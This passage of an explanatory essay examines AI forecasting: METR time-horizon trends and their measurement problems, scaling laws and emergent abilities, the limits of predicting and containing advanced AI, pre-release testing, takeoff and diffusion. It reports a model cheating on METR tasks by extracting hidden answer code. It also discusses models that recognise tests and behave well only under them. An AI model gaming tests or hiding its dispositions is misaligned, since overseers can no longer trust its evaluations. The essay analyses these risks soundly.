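That verdict may have been premature. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the scenario. But the scenario's curve kept steepening, and by late 2026 it reached tasks lasting months. Naam argues that this is more than a hundred times what AI does on real research tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, instead places progress several months ahead of the scenario, but he compares how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, while Naam compares the length of tasks. *AI 2027* can be too slow on one measure and much too fast on another, so it is hard to give it one overall grade.

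### Problems with the measurements

METR's suite was running out of hard tasks by early 2026. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, so the table above gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

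Changing the tasks also changes the scores. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on the larger one. This has little effect on the doubling time if METR measures old and new models on the same suite, but combining figures from different suites into one series would be misleading.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task without cheating.

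Other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data, which lets a model do well by remembering the answers. Even on an uncontaminated test, a model's score can vary widely depending on the software used with it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software tailored to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard software.

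A more philosophical difficulty is what it means for ability to grow exponentially. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is one doubling, and so is going from 100 hours to 200, but nobody has shown that the two are equal improvements. Lewis's argument undermines claims that AI is improving at a constant or accelerating rate. It matters less for forecasts of the time horizon, because a planner can care whether AI can do month-long tasks without assuming that task length measures general ability.

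### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a score that a program can compute. The people METR times know no more about the project than a new contractor would. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

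Companies have begun to publish data on real work. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour. Projecting the Epoch index onto METR's scale gives a horizon 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. That gap is about five doublings, or less than two years of progress at 131 days per doubling. Planners could allow for a constant lag by adding two years to METR's dates, but Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the projected horizon did.

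In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could do about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. OpenAI acknowledges that employees may also have changed which tasks they hand to agents.

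The right figures for planning depend on the purpose. Forecasts of office employment need the results for messy work at high reliability. METR's tidy tasks may be a better guide to cyberattacks than to office work, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and can try again if it failed.

### What could break the trend

METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best by far. It saw no slowdown, so it has not adopted a logistic curve, which would level off. But the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so a good fit to past data cannot rule out a slowdown soon.

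The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year recently, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A developer can increase spending on one kind of training very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but after that the spending can grow only as fast as the budget does.

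The trend could also steepen. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's index of its own models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the published report. The METR author who recalled the 2025 extrapolation noted that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The paper's forecast left out faster-than-exponential growth for lack of a good way to estimate it from the data.

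These possibilities matter more the further ahead a planner looks. Over 3.4 doublings, METR's fastest and slowest trends give dates a year apart. Over ten doublings, enough to reach tasks that would take a person eight years, the dates are almost three years apart. A change in the trend would also have much longer to take effect.

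## Why a new system's abilities and actions are hard to foresee

Even a correct forecast of next year's time horizon would not answer many of the questions people have about next year's AI systems. We could know that a system completes half of all week-long programming tasks without knowing whether it could break into a power company's network and, if so, whether it would do that while carrying out an unrelated instruction.

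Writers who call AI unpredictable often claim both that nobody can predict a system's abilities from the scale of its training and that nobody can predict the actions of a system more capable than they are. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, programmers know what their chess program can do but cannot predict all its moves.

### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. Its error, called the loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next, and researchers average it over a very large number of passages. A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that go into training. In its simplest form,

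*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from small, cheap training runs. If *b* is 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times as much computation always cuts the loss by about 11%.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, since too little of one limits what the others can achieve. The improvement must also end somewhere, because no model can predict the random part of a text. Within these limits, a developer can calculate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

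Customers and governments care about skills, however, and the loss is an average over every kind of text. Three-digit sums make up a tiny share of that text, so a model could go from getting nearly all of them wrong to getting most of them right with hardly any effect on the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

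### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The early evidence that abilities can appear abruptly came from comparing models with different numbers of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Ganguli and colleagues reported that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30%, barely better than guessing, while the largest scored 60%.

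Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and called them emergent. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. The scale at which an ability appears also varies. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 before it could do similar arithmetic, and better data can reduce the computation needed.

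Experts can easily misread a model's failure. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using much more computation. Before PaLM, a forecaster who saw scores stay flat as models grew had no good way to tell whether more computation would help.

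### Whether the jumps were real

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can make improvement look sudden even when a model's chance of reasoning correctly rises smoothly. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same results using continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

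Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right to solve it, and its chance of getting each step right is *p*, independent of the others. Its chance of solving the problem is then *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a model solves each problem with probability *p*¹⁰, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about eleven points to its score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 55. On a test of 200 such problems, a model with *p* = 0.5 would usually score zero, so the test would not show any of its progress up to that point. Large gaps between model sizes make the improvement look more sudden. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a few widely spaced points on a curve like *p*¹⁰ are enough to look like a jump. GPT-3's two largest sizes, 13 billion and 175 billion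 parameters, differed by more than a factor of ten.

A pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden even on a task with only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale. If the test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from zero to one when the score crosses it, although the model itself has not changed suddenly.

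Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They agreed that scoring only final answers could disguise gradual progress, but noted that abilities also emerged on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long chain of correct steps. They then measured the loss on six of the tasks. It improved even among small models that scored no better than chance, which supports the idea of hidden progress. But they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

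Later work suggests that some of the suddenness remains when the measure changes. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appear once the training loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains under continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The models' ability to add numbers fell into separate clusters, whether measured by exact matching or by a continuous error score. If some runs of the same size acquire a skill and others do not, their average describes neither group. A developer who can afford only one very large run would then need to estimate the probability that the skill will appear, as well as the expected score.

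Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some genuine discontinuities might exist, so the two sides are closer than the label "mirage" for their argument suggests. Scoring methods and gaps between model sizes probably explain much of the apparent suddenness in the 2022 graphs. But the jump is still real for anyone who depends on the final answer. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack that fails at the ninth step may do no damage. In such cases, the steps improve smoothly, but the consequences arrive late and all at once. To foresee them, a forecaster has to find the right underlying quantity and measure it accurately. Estimating *p* at 0.93 when the true value is 0.90 gives a predicted final score of 48% instead of 35%.

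### Forecasting skills from smaller models

Researchers have since tried to predict test scores directly, with mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some skills level off as models grow and others get worse. It therefore trains a neural network to extrapolate from a model's past scores and detailed losses, rather than choosing one formula in advance. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

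Neither error sounds large. But an average over many tasks can include a lot of scores that hardly change, and the hard case is a skill on which every available model scores about zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this case by making the test easier in small increments:

1. They take a benchmark that has worked solutions and give the models hints, for example by showing them the solution with some of its words hidden.
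2. They test small models at many hint levels. Even weak models get some answers right when the hints are strong enough.
3. They fit one S-shaped surface to all the scores. Leaving out terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, accuracy is σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃), where *C* is the logarithm of computation, *H* is the hint level and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1.
4. They set *H* to zero and *C* to the size of a larger model, which gives a forecast of its score without help.

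The method works because a hint has much the same effect as extra computation, so small models with hints can stand in for large models without them. In one trial, the researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast how a model trained with a thousand times as much computation would do on school mathematics problems. The larger model got 25.9% right, and the forecast was within three percentage points. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error to 12. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

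This is good evidence against the strong claim that nobody can foresee a skill until it appears. But the method is demanding because someone must write the test and its solutions first, or have a stronger model to supply the hints. The main results also leave out cases in which every model scored zero without hints, so they give little evidence about how often the method would forecast a skill that never appears. No method of this kind can forecast a skill that nobody has thought of testing.

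### Predicting a better player

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the best-known argument that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligent system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its every decision.

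The proof rules out much less than its title suggests. It applies only to predicting every decision, and someone could foresee nine decisions out of ten without being superintelligent. It also assumes that predicting a decision means thinking of it oneself. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment theory website Arbital, asks whether one could work through the calculations of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, by hand. In principle this would give the exact move, even if the person doing the arithmetic played chess badly. The practical equivalent for a modern system is to run a copy first and watch what it does. That requires knowing what situations the system will face, which is often the hardest part.

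Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction is still possible. His argument draws on an older idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with artificially enhanced intelligence. His editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as clever as such a character to work out everything the character would do.

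*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, observes that anyone who could predict each move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers built it to play better than they did, so they could not predict each of its moves. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could be confident that it would succeed against most opponents.

The article makes the difference precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about each player's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas one from Deep Blue is probably better than any the observer had found.

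Confidence about the result therefore comes from knowing the player's goal and how well it can achieve it. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, and nothing it did on the way to checkmate mattered outside the game. Neither condition is safe to assume for AGI. Yampolskiy notes that a system's real-world goal may be known only in abstract terms, such as improving the world, and that most routes to a desirable outcome have undesirable side effects. A company that tells an AI system to cut costs cares a lot about how it does so, so predicting that costs will fall is not enough.

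People can still rule out some actions without predicting the rest. A chess program that generates only legal moves will never make an illegal one, however strong it becomes. Yampolskiy cites the argument that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. So his conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible follows only if safety depends on the particular actions people cannot predict, rather than on limits that hold for all actions.

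### What undecidability results prove

Some researchers try to draw that premise from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Determining this is called the halting problem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem shows that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

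Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker could take any program and input and determine whether running them would harm people.
2. Choose any harmless program *T* and write a new program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* stops. The checker could therefore determine whether *T* stops.
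4. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

They extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* goes further, calling the problem fundamentally unsolvable.

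The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but people can still verify some particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers already prove useful facts about particular software, including operating systems.

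CSER also questions the assumption that an AI system can run any program, since designers could build one that can't. This objection is weaker in practice, because an AI agent that writes and runs its own code can run almost any program given enough memory and time, and developers sell such agents because that ability is useful. But being able to run arbitrary code does not make every fact about an agent unprovable. Its operators might still prove that the computer it runs on cannot send messages to the outside world.

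Real computers also have finite memory, whereas Turing's theorem concerns machines with no such limit. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and always stops. If its input has *L* bits, someone could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs, so the question is decidable. Checking them all is infeasible in practice, because an input of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible values. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a general checker remains impossible even if it only has to cover all finite hardware. This answers the objection about memory, but the result again concerns a whole class of systems.

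A more serious obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that someone can write a perfectly reliable set of rules against harm in a programming language. Melo and colleagues start from a function that judges whether each output is acceptable, and they call defining it the main practical difficulty. Nobody has a formula for harm that covers medical advice, share trading and conversations with teenagers. Without one, a complete proof of safety would be impossible even if the halting problem could be solved.

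The disagreement about what to do is smaller than the titles suggest. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, people will have to accept an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. Haider recommends risk management. CSER agrees that complex systems may have unforeseen consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### What tests before release can miss

Developers can't check every input, so they test a sample. If a model gives no harmful answers in 10,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With ten million requests a day, a rate at that limit would still produce about 3,000 harmful answers daily. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Short test conversations, however many, would not have revealed how Bing's "Sydney" chatbot behaved in long ones.

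Tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Ganguli and colleagues warn that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to provide the right input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make the model discuss any subject. Further training can also add abilities that the original developer never tested.

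Users may also discover better ways to use a model after its release. Wei and colleagues found that the large models they tested got better at mathematical word problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, but smaller models did not. A tester who didn't know about this technique would have underestimated the large models. The software around a model can matter just as much, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

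A model that scores zero on a test can also be close to succeeding. In the experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, models scored near zero on the school mathematics problems until their training reached about 10²² operations. When the researchers showed them half the words of each solution, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. Some of that score may have come from copying the visible words. But the result suggests that a model that fails a test on its own could still help a person who already knows part of the answer, which matters if the test is about making a weapon.

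Testing a system's dispositions, or what it tends to do, is even harder than testing what it can do, because the system may behave differently under test. This could happen without anything like human cunning. If training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well in those situations and could behave quite differently in others. Melo and colleagues describe how a large enough model might follow the intended objective during training and switch to another in use, though they consider this unlikely in smaller models.

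Their proof uses an extreme version of the problem, in which a model runs the safety checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A real model can defeat a test with less exact knowledge, because it only needs to detect a difference between the test and ordinary use. There are often many such differences, such as invented company names or unusually tidy instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol has already exploited details of how a test worked to cheat on METR's tasks. This differs from behaving well only when observed, but it depends on similar information.

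The more often a dangerous model would pass a test, the less reassuring a pass is. Suppose a safe model would always pass, and developers initially think there is a 10% chance that their model has a dangerous disposition. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. Repeating the test a thousand times adds almost no evidence if the same cues reveal each time that it is a test.

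## Why the speed and size of AGI's effects are disputed

Suppose two forecasters agree that a company will build AGI in 2032 and agree on everything the system will be able to do when it first runs. One expects copies of it to take over AI research and produce something far beyond human ability by 2033. The other expects hospitals, courts and factories to spend the 2030s and 2040s working out how to use it. They would want very different policies, and a more accurate arrival date would not reduce their disagreement.

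The dispute is about takeoff, the rise in capability from about human level to far beyond it, and diffusion, the spread of a capability through firms and society once it exists. Either could be fast while the other is slow.

### What counts as a fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. People would have almost no chance to respond to a fast takeoff, but a slow one would leave time for new laws and institutions.

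In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would involve growth of about 19% a year, whereas at recent growth rates the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought developers would probably build a slightly worse system before the revolutionary one, and people would already be using the earlier system to make money.

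The two definitions can classify the same events differently. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in 18 months, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition. By Christiano's, it would be slow if earlier systems had already doubled world output over four years, and fast if they had barely affected the economy before output doubled in one year. If firms adopted AI too gradually for output ever to double in a year, Christiano's definition would not apply.

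### When AI improves AI

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems help researchers build better systems, which then help even more. Tom Davidson modelled this loop in 2023 for Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it. His median estimate was about three years.

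Davidson built on Cotra's comparison between the computation a system needs and the computation developers can afford. Suppose a more capable system needs ten thousand times as much computation as a less capable one. If the amount of computation developers can afford quadruples every year, closing that gap takes 6.6 years. If AI speeds up research and chip production enough for that amount to grow sixteenfold a year, closing the gap takes 3.3 years.

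Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

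| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | Progress slows down |
| 1 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | Progress accelerates |

If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the formula gives infinitely many more doublings in the next two and a half years. Some physical limit would end the process long before that, but the formula does not include one. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same two opposing effects, diminishing returns and self-improvement. It adds that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, so developers have not yet had to rely on better software alone.

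The simplest case probably exaggerates the loop, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If doubling software efficiency made research only 1.4 times as fast, *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. So two people who agree about how quickly ideas get harder to find can still disagree about takeoff if only one of them thinks good researchers can make do with fewer experiments.

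*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists, works through a series of such models. Two of the authors summarised it in a research note for METR (2026). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth. The important quantity is the strength of the feedback, and its most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Acceleration could fizzle out if data, chips or experiments ran short, or if AI became better at research without becoming better at much else. The two authors do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

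### How much AI speeds up research now

AI companies report a sharp rise in their own use of AI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. Code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). These self-reported figures are good evidence that researchers use AI heavily, but a company can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

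Estimates by staff are even harder to interpret. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and in May it had already criticised Anthropic's earlier surveys for their framing and small samples. In that review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low if it had only had the evidence in the company's original risk report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

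There is experimental evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may no longer exist, but people may still be poor judges of their own productivity.

Even an accurate estimate of 12 would not mean that Anthropic makes progress 12 times as fast. Suppose programming takes up 60% of a research project and waiting for experiments the other 40%. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 0.6/12 + 0.4 = 0.45 of its original time, so it goes only about 2.2 times as fast. These shares are invented, but the example shows how individuals could see large gains while the company sees a much smaller one.

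METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best outside evidence on the size of that gain. After spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi quotes METR as saying that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although it thought other causes had probably been important in late 2025.

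Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

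The comparison may also exaggerate the change. According to Infobae, METR warned that its index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A doubling from a low starting point would be weaker evidence of AI's contribution than a doubling from a normal one.

Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and planned to have stricter security and monitoring in place by then. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August it did not believe its models had reached that point. After reading the November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already passed it. On METR's central estimates, the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2 times the old one,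 so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. Anthropic had therefore passed the threshold if it measures total progress, but not if it measures only AI's contribution, though the estimates are too uncertain to tell 1.7 from 2.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. People still directed the research, and most of the speedup came from AI assisting them.

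This matches what METR found when it tested agents working alone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each further 1% of speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. In METR's later tests, models did worse on tasks requiring judgement, which is consistent with this.

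*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower ones. Several researchers had observed that agents contribute to frontier research but find only the easy improvements. If so, a new agent could produce a burst of improvements and then run out of ones it can find. Extrapolating from the burst would overestimate future progress, unless the improvements helped researchers build a more capable agent. Whether they do is the main question about takeoff, and one year of faster progress at one company is not enough evidence to answer it.

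### Why diffusion could take decades

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even sudden improvements in AI methods would change the economy gradually. A method first has to become a useful product, which can happen in a laboratory. People then have to adopt the product and firms have to reorganise around it, which depends on customers, managers and regulators.

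Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electrification had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. It took experiments across many industries to discover which arrangements worked.

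The risk of serious mistakes slows adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had performed well in internal tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One reason was that it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that most of the roughly 50 systems they studied for predicting individuals' behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, still used decades-old statistical techniques.

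Some knowledge also takes time to acquire. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make them safe enough for one set of roads before they could collect data on harder ones. A more intelligent system would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. Organisations also rarely write down everything their employees know, and privacy rules limit what they can share with an AI company.

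### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

AGI could do some of the work of its own adoption, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. A system that does most intellectual work as well as people could write the software that connects it to a company's records, study how employees handle unusual cases and train them to work with it. If an established firm refused to reorganise, a new competitor could start with AI in most of its jobs.

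This reply is strongest when the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour. If a bank takes three years to adopt AI because it lacks programmers, AGI could help a great deal. But if the delay comes from a regulator who wants evidence from a full business cycle, even a very capable system can't produce that evidence much faster. Industries face each kind of obstacle to different degrees, so AI could transform software in a few years but take several decades to transform surgery.

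Early adoption figures fit both views. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, which had been adopted faster than personal computers were. But most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it may have spread more slowly than personal computers did, if measured by intensity of use.

Spending has since grown quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from combining companies with different growth rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic makes up more of the total, even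 if neither company grows faster.

Better systems may also spread faster than worse ones. OpenAI's spending on agents rose steeply in late July 2026, and Willison's best guess is that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, one better model greatly increased use within weeks. However, OpenAI's researchers are not typical customers, since they work with AI professionally and their company pays for their use.

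It is harder to tell whether this use produces more value. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt such large gains. The difficulty is partly that people use AI to do different tasks. A programmer might use AI to build ten charts in a day instead of a month, but without it she would have built only the one chart that someone needed. She does the new tasks far faster, but the value of her work may hardly have changed. METR also had to redesign its next productivity experiment because AI use had become so widespread that it skewed who took part and which tasks were included.

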